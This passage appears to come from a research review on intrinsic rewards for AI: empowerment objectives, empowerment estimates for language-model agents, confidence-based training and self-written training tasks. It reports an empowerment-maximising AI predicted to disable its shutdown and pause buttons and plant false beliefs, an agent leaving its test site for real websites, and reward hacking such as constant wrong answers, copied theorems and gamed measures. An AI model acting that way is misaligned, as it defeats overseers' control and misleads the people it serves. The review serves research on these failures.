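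The AI's reward at each moment combines everyone's power:

reward = −(Σ 2^(−W))^1.1

Someone with no power adds 1 to this sum, someone with 1 bit of power adds 1/2, and someone with 10 bits adds about 0.001. Two people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1. If the AI took all power from one of them to raise the other to 10 bits, the sum would rise to 1.001, so the AI would not do it. No gain to the other person could make up for the loss. The exponent of 1.1 adds a mild preference for keeping power steady over time.

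Heitzig and Potham have the AI maximise this objective softly, meaning that it usually picks better actions but does not always pick the best. In their experiment, the expected long-term reward is negative, and the probability of an action is proportional to the size of that reward to the power of −5. An action whose expected reward is 10 per cent more negative than that of the best action is 62 per cent as likely, and one whose expected reward is twice as negative is 1/32 as likely. This randomness lets the AI explore and makes it less likely to push to an extreme some aspect of power that the formula leaves out. But it does not correct errors in the formula, so if a harmful plan scores far above all the others under the formula, the AI will still usually choose it.

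In a small gridworld, a robot trained on this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped aside so that a person could pass. It did this in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also worked out from the equations that their AI would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible command, partly because the delay preserves the person's choice. The AI would eventually obey, because a choice it never carried out would not count as a choice.

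Some of their predictions are less reassuring. The AI would generally disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call these effects undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power.

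### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used effective empowerment to measure how much influence language-model agents have over what happens next. They did not train the agents to increase their empowerment, so the results show how empowerment relates to ability but not what agents would do to increase it.

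Their method, EELMA, works from written records of what an agent observed and did. One network turns each text into a short list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get similar lists. Two more networks then learn to distinguish real later observations from mismatched ones, as in the method Myers and colleagues used. In a text gridworld with varied wording, EELMA's typical error was about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for a method that counts each distinct sentence as a different state.

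Agents with higher empowerment estimates generally did better at their tasks. In gridworlds, removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced the estimate from 0.19 bits to about 0.01, and performance fell too. Song and colleagues also tested four models in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four areas, the rank correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings.

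The exceptions show that high empowerment does not always mean success. On the simulated shopping site, the estimates were high for every model and had little to do with success, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices. In the Reddit tasks, one model did badly but had high empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it left the test site for real websites, where it had many pages to visit.

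On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, the empowerment estimate rose with model size, as did performance. But on the retail tasks, where all three models failed at least 93 per cent of the time, the smaller models had the higher estimates because they invented many invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. An agent trained to maximise this estimate could probably learn to do the same, since varied error messages are easier to obtain than real control. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could lead agents to game the measure.

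The estimate can also mark when an agent gains access to something. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a site's administration panel. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information cannot be negative, but this estimate of it can. A monitor could use such jumps to flag actions for a person to check, without needing a list of every action that might be dangerous.

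### Language models trained to empower users

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained models to complete programmers' code. Coding assistants often write too much and guess wrongly what the programmer wants, and the programmer then has to fix the code. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

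They reasoned that a person typing predictable text has little empowerment at that moment, because the next word cannot carry more information about the rest of the program than its own entropy, which is low. For each training example, they cut off a finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed, at each possible length. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose surprise stayed below a threshold. A threshold of 0.32 bits admits only continuations to which the model gave a total probability above 80 per cent.

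In the main simulated test, another language model played the programmer, and with the smallest of the three assistants it solved more than twice as many problems as with any alternative method. Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people to compare their assistant with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the trained assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted from it.

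These results support the rule for when to stop writing, but the rule measures unpredictability rather than control. A variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, yet the assistant would leave it to the programmer as if it were an important decision. Du and colleagues' measure also counted noise as influence.

Ellis and colleagues reported neither hoarding nor obstruction, but they did not test for either, and their set-up left little room for them. The assistant learned from finished programs, not by trying out ways to raise a person's empowerment, so it could not discover that blocking a choice can be rewarded. It also could not preserve the programmer's options by writing nothing, because the method keeps the longest predictable passage. The programmer could reject any suggestion, unlike the pilot whose copilot kept the lander in the air.

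## Language models rewarded for their own certainty, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to solve problems by rewarding them for confidence in their own answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, instead samples several solutions to a problem and reinforces those whose final answer matches a reference answer. Supplying reference answers becomes expensive as problems approach the limits of human expertise. Yang, Fu and colleagues add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that many tasks, such as creative writing, have no single correct answer.

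A reward for confidence avoids this cost. It relies on the assumption that a model is more confident, and agrees with itself more often, when it is right. The training problems still come from outside the model, but the reward is intrinsic because its formula uses only the model's outputs.

### Measuring confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let p_t be its probability distribution for the t-th token of an answer with n tokens, and let U be the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Two common rewards are

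token-entropy reward = −(1/n) Σ H(p_t)

self-certainty = (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

Suppose a model chooses among four tokens. If it gives each a probability of 1/4, the entropy is 2 bits and the self-certainty is 0. If it gives one token 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits and the self-certainty rises to 2.99 bits. Self-certainty can keep rising without limit as entropy approaches its minimum of zero. Cutting the probability of each unlikely token to 0.01 per cent raises self-certainty to 7.97 bits, although the model's choice of token hardly changes.

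Majority voting ignores these probabilities and compares final answers. As *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the procedure, the model answers the same problem several times, and the reward is

majority-vote reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

Systems in which models write their own training problems often use the same vote.

### Constant answers as a dark room

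Another reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. This is the negative of the answer's average surprise, so a model trained on it is a surprise minimiser whose observations are its own words. It can reach zero surprise by writing the same text every time.

Majority voting can have a similar result. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that learned to answer 0 to science problems. On one problem about a sucrose solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning contained the correct answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but its final answer to both was 0. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

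The comparison with a dark room is imperfect because the model cannot avoid new problems. It makes its output predictable instead of its input, which is a case of self-predictability. The vote also leaves the reasoning free to vary, as the science example shows. A model that gave the right answer to every problem would earn the same full reward as one that always answered 0, just as the dark room and the switch room are tied for some surprise minimisers. But a model that is sometimes unsure can earn more by always answering 0 than by continuing to attempt the problems.

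### Why confidence grows around the first preference

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority voting does to a model's answers to a single problem. In each round, training tries to maximise

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_old)

Here π is the new policy, π_old is the policy at the start of the round, and β is the cost of moving away from it. With the reward r held fixed, the best new policy is

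π_new(y) = π_old(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is a complete solution and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is 1 for solutions that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer starts with a share p, its new share is therefore

p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). Suppose a wrong answer has 40 per cent of the probability, the right answer has 35 per cent, and several others share the remaining 25 per cent. With β = 1, and each round taken to its optimum, the shares change as follows:

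| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the 40 per cent answer had been right, the same arithmetic would have strengthened it just as quickly. He et al. call this process sharpening.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that each update moves its share at least some minimum fraction of the way towards that round's optimum. Under these assumptions, the share approaches 100 per cent. If every round reaches its optimum, the combined share of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, or about 0.37 when β = 1. Actual training takes only one step before collecting new votes, so the majority share grows more slowly.

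In the limit, the model keeps its original mixture of solutions that lead to the majority answer and drops the others. The theorem therefore predicts one fixed answer for each problem, which can differ from problem to problem.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four problems, using 1,024 sampled answers per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15 per cent after the first step to 98.5–99.8 per cent after 50. The first assumption is less secure with the eight samples they normally used. In the example above, the right answer would beat the wrong one in over a third of the opening votes, so chance in the early steps could change which answer wins. The theorem also covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch a proof for most of the other rewards and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

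### Early gains, then collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems from the AIME and AMC competitions. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the votes agreed more while accuracy fell.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples per problem, the batch size and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and training collapsed sooner with more samples. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the full pass through the data. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after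 roughly four passes.

They also compared five rewards, which failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |
| Average token entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. At 90 per cent per token, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35 per cent and a 100-token answer about 0.003 per cent, so rewarding this probability favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favours repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and raise the average confidence.

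*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's self-certainty can rise while its accuracy falls. One trained model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. Its average self-certainty was higher than at an earlier, more accurate stage of training. In another run, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 73.43 per cent to zero.

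To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Some of the early gains come from better formatting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained three base models on self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability. Performance generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below the starting level. They broke down one model's answers to a mathematics test:

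| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The score rose at first because the model learned to put its answers where the grading program would find them. The number of right answers did not increase. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but that is the sum of its wrong answers.)

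Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction or a new line of reasoning, became rarer during training. In Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether restoring those words would restore accuracy. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little, perhaps because they had fewer formatting errors to correct.

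### How separate problems end with one answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses the parameters that all problems share to explain why a model would answer 0 to everything, which the sharpening theorem does not explain. A change to those parameters might, for example, make the model more likely to answer 0 whatever the question.

Ding's simplest model has N problems, each with two possible answers. Let p be the probability of the first answer to a problem and z = ln[p/(1 − p)]. With three votes per problem, the expected push on z is

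F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This push favours whichever answer is already ahead. When the problems share parameters, z for problem i changes at the rate

(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × average F over all problems

where η is the size of the training steps and λ is the strength of the shared influence. If half the problems lean each way by the same amount, the average is zero and each problem sharpens separately. But a small imbalance grows while the problems are undecided, which here means that p is between about 21 and 79 per cent.

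Because training divides its attention among N problems, each takes longer to settle when N is large. The shared bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N, so it has more time to take over. Ding calculates that this happens above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving the shared influence roughly quadruples the number of problems that training can handle safely.

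In a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism. The formula is less useful for predicting whether a particular run will collapse. Estimates based on the untrained network ranked runs by risk but underestimated collapse, and were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

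### Why training on wrong votes can help

Ding's explanation fits an earlier finding by He and colleagues, who trained models for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the model's answers soon became almost completely consistent, but it still did well on other problems.

This makes confidence rewards suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled problems it is about to answer. When He and colleagues tried this with 40 AMC problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. Accuracy also improved on AIME problems outside the training set.

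Training can help even when the votes are wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems whose original majority answers were almost all incorrect. The model became more confident in those answers, yet its scores on other competition problems improved. In a smaller experiment, they trained the model separately on each of six problems for which it mostly rewarded wrong answers. Each time, it learned to solve two problems outside its training data that it had previously got wrong.

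If training only sharpened each problem separately, the trained model could at best give the original majority answer every time. He and colleagues compared trained models with that limit on 30 AIME problems, estimating the limit from 1,024 answers per problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the original majority answer was right 50.8 per cent of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1 per cent. The test is small, but the difference is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that these rewards only amplify existing preferences, because something learned on one problem must have helped with others.

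Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen. Each training step adds up the changes computed from each problem in a batch. In batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. Errors therefore matter mainly if they push the model in the same direction.

When errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful signal eventually grows in proportion to that number. A batch 100 times larger can then have 100 times the signal but only 10 times the error. Wilson and colleagues found that, in five models, the expected updates from majority votes and from true answers pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. On 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong, one batch update still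 moved the model towards the right answer in 82 per cent of cases.

Wilson and colleagues then deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing up to 30 per cent at random did not change the direction of the update. But when they reversed the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer agreed with the original. A misconception that affects many problems could have a similar effect.

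These measurements cover single updates. Training on true answers still gave better final results than voting, and small shared errors can accumulate over many steps, as Ding describes. Voting can therefore work well for a limited time but still be unsafe to continue indefinitely.

### Using confidence more selectively

Lu and colleagues kept the confidence reward but made it harder to earn. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens. It ranks the tokens in each eligible answer from most to least certain and averages their self-certainty in ten windows along this ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows. An answer earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem. SIF skips problems where all the eligible answers receive the same reward.

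The length rule prevents the model from earning rewards with very short answers, and the windows prevent a few tokens predicted with extremely high confidence from dominating the average. The table shows average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. The SIF results come from the end of training, while the results for the other trained models come from the best version of each found during training.

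| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

SIF beat plain self-certainty on all three models. It also beat training on true answers on the two Qwen models, but not on Llama. Ding notes that even random rewards can improve some base models, so a gain alone does not show that the reward identifies good reasoning.

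When Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most self-certain answers in each group, accuracy on one test peaked at 75.9 per cent but ended at 6.1 per cent. Accuracy also declined severely when they discarded answers at random. SIF slowed the decline but did not stop it, and accuracy on its training batches fell from 75.2 per cent midway through training to 71.1 per cent at the end. They tested only small models on a fairly small training set, so it is unclear how long the improvement would last in larger runs.

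### Outside checks, novelty and penalties for drift

An outside check, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, can distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. This is the strongest remedy, but it gives up the purely intrinsic reward and works only on tasks that a program can check.

He and colleagues tried an intermediate approach with Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. One model both proposed solutions and checked them against written rules. Around step 200 it began to exploit its own checking, but the rewards later became more accurate and true performance kept improving. The method worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. A version of the model trained to follow instructions succeeded with both sets of checking instructions tested, but the base model succeeded with only one. The method may also fail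 on arguments whose flaws the model doesn't recognise, even if the model can check arithmetic.

Another approach compares answers to different wordings of the same question. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the votes stayed stable with this approach but declined sharply with plain majority voting. The comparison tests whether an answer depends on the wording, but a model that answered 0 to every version would still pass.

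Novelty bonuses counteract the loss of variety more directly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers whose intermediate steps point consistently towards the final answer. It adds a curiosity bonus for surprising steps and subtracts a penalty when the model's token probabilities are far from uniform. The results were close to those of training on true answers. On its own, the bonus would on average be highest for random tokens, which would turn the model's own text into a noisy TV, so the consistency reward has to outweigh the incentive to produce them.

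Ding tested a different bonus, which rewarded variety in the answers across a batch of problems. It stopped the small Transformer from drifting towards a single answer, but the answers came to share another pattern that was also unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell. A model can earn such a bonus by giving many different wrong answers.

Penalties for drifting from the original model have been of limited help. In He and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, a penalty of strength β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. *No Free Lunch* used the same strength by default and still found a decline.

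The sharpening formula suggests why. The worked example limited each round's change from the previous round's policy, but not the total drift. If the penalty always refers to the original model and the same answer keeps winning, a β of 1 stops the answer that started at 40 per cent from rising above 64 per cent. But a β of 0.005 multiplies its original odds by e²⁰⁰, so its share can reach almost 100 per cent. Keeping it below 50 per cent would require a β above about 2.5. (Training programs often rescale rewards, so the exact values would differ in practice.) A penalty that strong would also stop a correct answer from rising above 50 per cent, because the formula is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

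### The pretrained model as a prior

Friston answered the dark room problem by appealing to an animal's prior expectations. A pretrained language model also starts with expectations, learned from text, and the early gains show that these can steer confidence training towards good answers.

In Friston's account, the prior helps define what the animal seeks, whereas the reward in majority voting does not refer to the pretrained model. Pretraining only determines which answer is likely to win the first votes, and training then strengthens that answer. The model's prior also consists of beliefs about many separate problems, some of them wrong, so it cannot protect the model the way a fixed expectation of food protects an animal from starving.

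Confidence training changes the model that produces the predictions, so the prior shifts too, unlike the fixed blood-sugar prediction that Van de Cruys and colleagues described. The agent in the four-room world changed in a similar way when it came to expect darkness after spending time in the dark. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model would preserve more of its expectations, including the mistaken ones.

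He and colleagues found that starting models differed greatly in how long they lasted. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while more than 80 per cent of the rewards for a Qwen model already trained on worked solutions stayed accurate throughout the experiment. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under majority voting also tended to gain more from training on true answers. They propose using the time to collapse as a test of a model's prior that takes little compute. They say the test requires no reference answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agree with the true ones, which can't be measured without reference answers.

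## Language models that write their own training tasks, 2025 to 2026

Training a model on its own confidence still requires a supply of tasks. Since 2025, researchers have had language models write the tasks too. The model plays two roles, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. The solver earns reward for good answers, and the proposer earns it for tasks that should help the solver improve. Because all the tasks come from the proposer, what the model learns depends largely on the proposer's reward formula.

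### Three proposer and solver systems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose and to solve Python puzzles. The proposer writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the true output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. Training started from one program, which returns its input unchanged. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on programs.

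Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics questions. They trained two copies of one model, one to propose questions and one to solve them, and took the answers from majority votes, since no program supplied them. Over three rounds, a model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests. Questions from an untrained proposer raised its score by only 1.8 points, according to the *R-Zero* project page. But the majority answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that their accuracy fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

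In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave the proposer only a topic, such as algebra word problems. For arithmetic and algebra, they rewarded agreement with the majority answer. For programming problems, the proposer also wrote tests that the solver's program had to pass. Accuracy rose from 79.1 to 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. A comparison run that rewarded formatting instead of agreement reached 82.6 and 55.3 per cent, so better formatting may explain most of the gain on linear equations.

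### Rewards for middling difficulty

Let p be the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed. The simplest rewards for the proposer would be

reward for failure = 1 − p

reward for success = p

Rewarding the task writer when the solver fails favours impossible tasks, such as naming the largest whole number, while rewarding it when the solver succeeds favours trivial ones, such as adding 1 and 1. The solver learns little from either, because its success rate p is 0 or 1, so all its attempts score the same and training has no better attempts to strengthen.

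Huang and colleagues used a reward that peaks in the middle:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, because the true answer is unknown. Chen and colleagues use a simpler reward for arithmetic and algebra, which is 0 if all the answers agree or all differ, and 1 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues' reward is 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed.

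| p | Reward for failure | Reward for success | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward favours fairly hard tasks, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver's true success rate is q and it makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest when q is about 26 per cent. With more attempts, the q that maximises the reward moves closer to zero.

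### Coin flips

A question can be moderately difficult and still teach the solver nothing. Suppose the proposer writes, "I tossed a coin this morning. Did it land heads or tails?" The solver will be right half the time no matter how long it practises. Its failure rate mixes what it could still learn with irreducible noise, as surprise does for an agent watching a noisy TV. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is.

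If the solver makes eight attempts and picks each side equally often, on average 64 per cent of its answers will agree. The coin question then earns the proposer an average reward of about 0.73, out of a maximum of 1. R-Zero also filters questions before training the solver, keeping those with agreement between 30 and 80 per cent, and the coin question passes 93 per cent of the time. Training then rewards the solver for giving whichever answer happened to win the vote.

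Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that R-Zero produces more and more questions that have no proper answer, usually because a condition is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each round, and the share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Only 27.6 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were valid, so the filter made the problem worse.

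Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did harm by training the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The model averaged 46.5 per cent on mathematics tests after training on the original set and 49.9 per cent after training on the repaired one.

### A gate for repeatable programs

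To guard against programs with random output, Absolute Zero runs each proposed program twice and discards it if the outputs differ. This is a data gate, a check that decides which tasks may enter the training pool. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how important this gate is.

A model with 4 billion parameters served as both proposer and solver during training. In the coding task, the solver predicts what a Python program will print. In the other task, it predicts the output of an expression in a small language invented for the experiment, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every expression that runs has exactly one output, a whole number.

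The proposer's reward was the solver's failure rate. In some runs the program's true output decided whether an attempt had failed, while in others the output claimed by the proposer did. The solver's reward depended either on matching the true output or on how many of its 16 attempts agreed. With the gate on, a program entered the pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any readable task could enter. (In the invented language, the gate instead required an expression to give a result for each of 25 pairs of inputs.)

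| Gate | Proposer's tasks scored by | Solver rewarded for | Coding accuracy | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True outputs | True outputs | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True outputs | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claims | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True outputs | True outputs | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claims | True outputs | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True outputs | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
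| Off | Its own claims | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on the coding task and 0.53 in the invented language. On the coding task, every run with the gate improved greatly and every run without it fell almost to zero.

Without the gate, solvers in the coding runs that were rewarded for agreement settled on shared wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, nearly all their attempts agreed and nearly all were wrong. Majority voting produces the same sharpening, and both resemble the dark room for the same reason.

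When the solver's reward came from true outputs, the pool filled with programs whose output was effectively random. Some depended on the order in which Python listed a collection, which can change from run to run, and others on how the computer displayed decimals or on side effects. These programs are noisy TVs. If a program picks one of 16 outputs at random, the solver fails 15 times out of 16 and the proposer is well rewarded. Like the agent with the remote control in the maze, the proposer can always produce more noise. Such programs explain why the solver stopped learning, but not why it ended so far below its starting accuracy.

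Without the gate, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy in the invented language. Nobody can write a random program in that language, so it already excluded some of the tasks the gate would reject. This result is an exception to Pu and colleagues' broader claim that no reward they tested is enough without a gate. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, since they could agree on a wrong answer even when a single right answer existed. The improvements with the gate are less certain here than on the coding task because the test had only 150 problems per run.

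Pu and colleagues compared two coding runs that had no gate and rewarded the solver for agreement among its attempts. The solver collapsed into a false consensus sooner when the proposer's reward depended on true outputs instead of the proposer's own claims. They attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily, and call it the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". The results in the invented language give it little support, because the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy there, 0.38 against 0.18.

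Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected tasks through the gate. With a 5 per cent leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on the coding task was still 0.65 with a 20 per cent leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40 per cent leak. This collapse was not visible in the average score on a broader set of tests, which was 0.33, compared with 0.31 before training.

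Running a program twice can fail to reveal that its output is random. A program that prints the result of one fair coin toss passes half the time, and reducing that to less than one in a thousand would take 11 runs. The gate was still good enough for these experiments, but they lasted at most 700 steps. In He and colleagues' work, the most stable run with majority voting collapsed only after about 1,000 steps, so the gate may have delayed the false consensus instead of preventing it.

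*Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses a similar gate for agents that carry out long tasks. It discards any task whose completion a program cannot verify and gives the proposer no reward for it.

### Estimating what a task would teach

A gate can reject random tasks but does not identify which of the remaining ones are worth practising. The most direct test is to train a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and measure how much it improves on other problems. SOAR rewards its proposer for this improvement, which is a return to learning progress as the objective. This takes a lot of compute, because each step of the proposer's training requires many training runs for the solver.

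*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without these extra runs. It uses gradients, which show how small changes to each of a model's parameters would change its error. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified answer, and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by approximately η g·g_ref. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

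reward = g·g_ref / (|g| |g_ref|)

The reward is 1 if practising the task changes the model in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, 0 if the change is unrelated to that direction, and −1 if the change is in exactly the opposite direction. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents the proposer from raising its reward just by writing tasks with large gradients.

The coding experiments used a reference set of 32 mathematics problems withheld from the proposer. Over three runs, average accuracy with CompassPlay was higher than with Absolute Zero's reward, by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 points on mathematics tests. But each step took about a third more computing time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the differences were only 1.0 and 0.7 points. The reference problems also come from people, so what counts as worth learning no longer depends on the proposer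 alone.

In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It received a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference gradient came from that proof. The proposer learned to copy the theorem, and by iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems it wrote were near-copies, many with only the names changed. A proof checker cannot prevent this, because a renamed theorem is still valid.

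Multiplying the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the original kept near-copies below 0.5 per cent. CompassPlay then needed 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours to match the results of a reward for difficulty. By the end, its solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each method was run only once, so the final difference could be due to chance.

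In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to train the proposer without running the solver, because a single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. They trained a probe, a small network that takes another model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a solver would succeed on one to three of eight attempts. They used the probe's prediction as the proposer's reward.

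For a solver with 3 billion parameters, the share of coding tasks in this range rose from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent. A proposer trained on real solver attempts reached 14.0 per cent, using more than twice as many attempts. However, the probe estimates difficulty, which is only an indirect sign of what a solver would learn from a task. Wolf and colleagues also mainly counted tasks in the target range instead of measuring how much a solver learned from them.

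The proposer also came to satisfy the probe with a narrow range of tasks. After training, about 74 per cent of its tasks were about sorting and ordering, up from 32 per cent before. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this share only to 69 per cent and lost some of the gain in useful difficulty.

### Loss of variety

Valid tasks can become repetitive even when nobody rewards copying. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) notes that systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero often stop improving early or get worse. One reason it gives is that a model's tasks drift towards what the model already knows.

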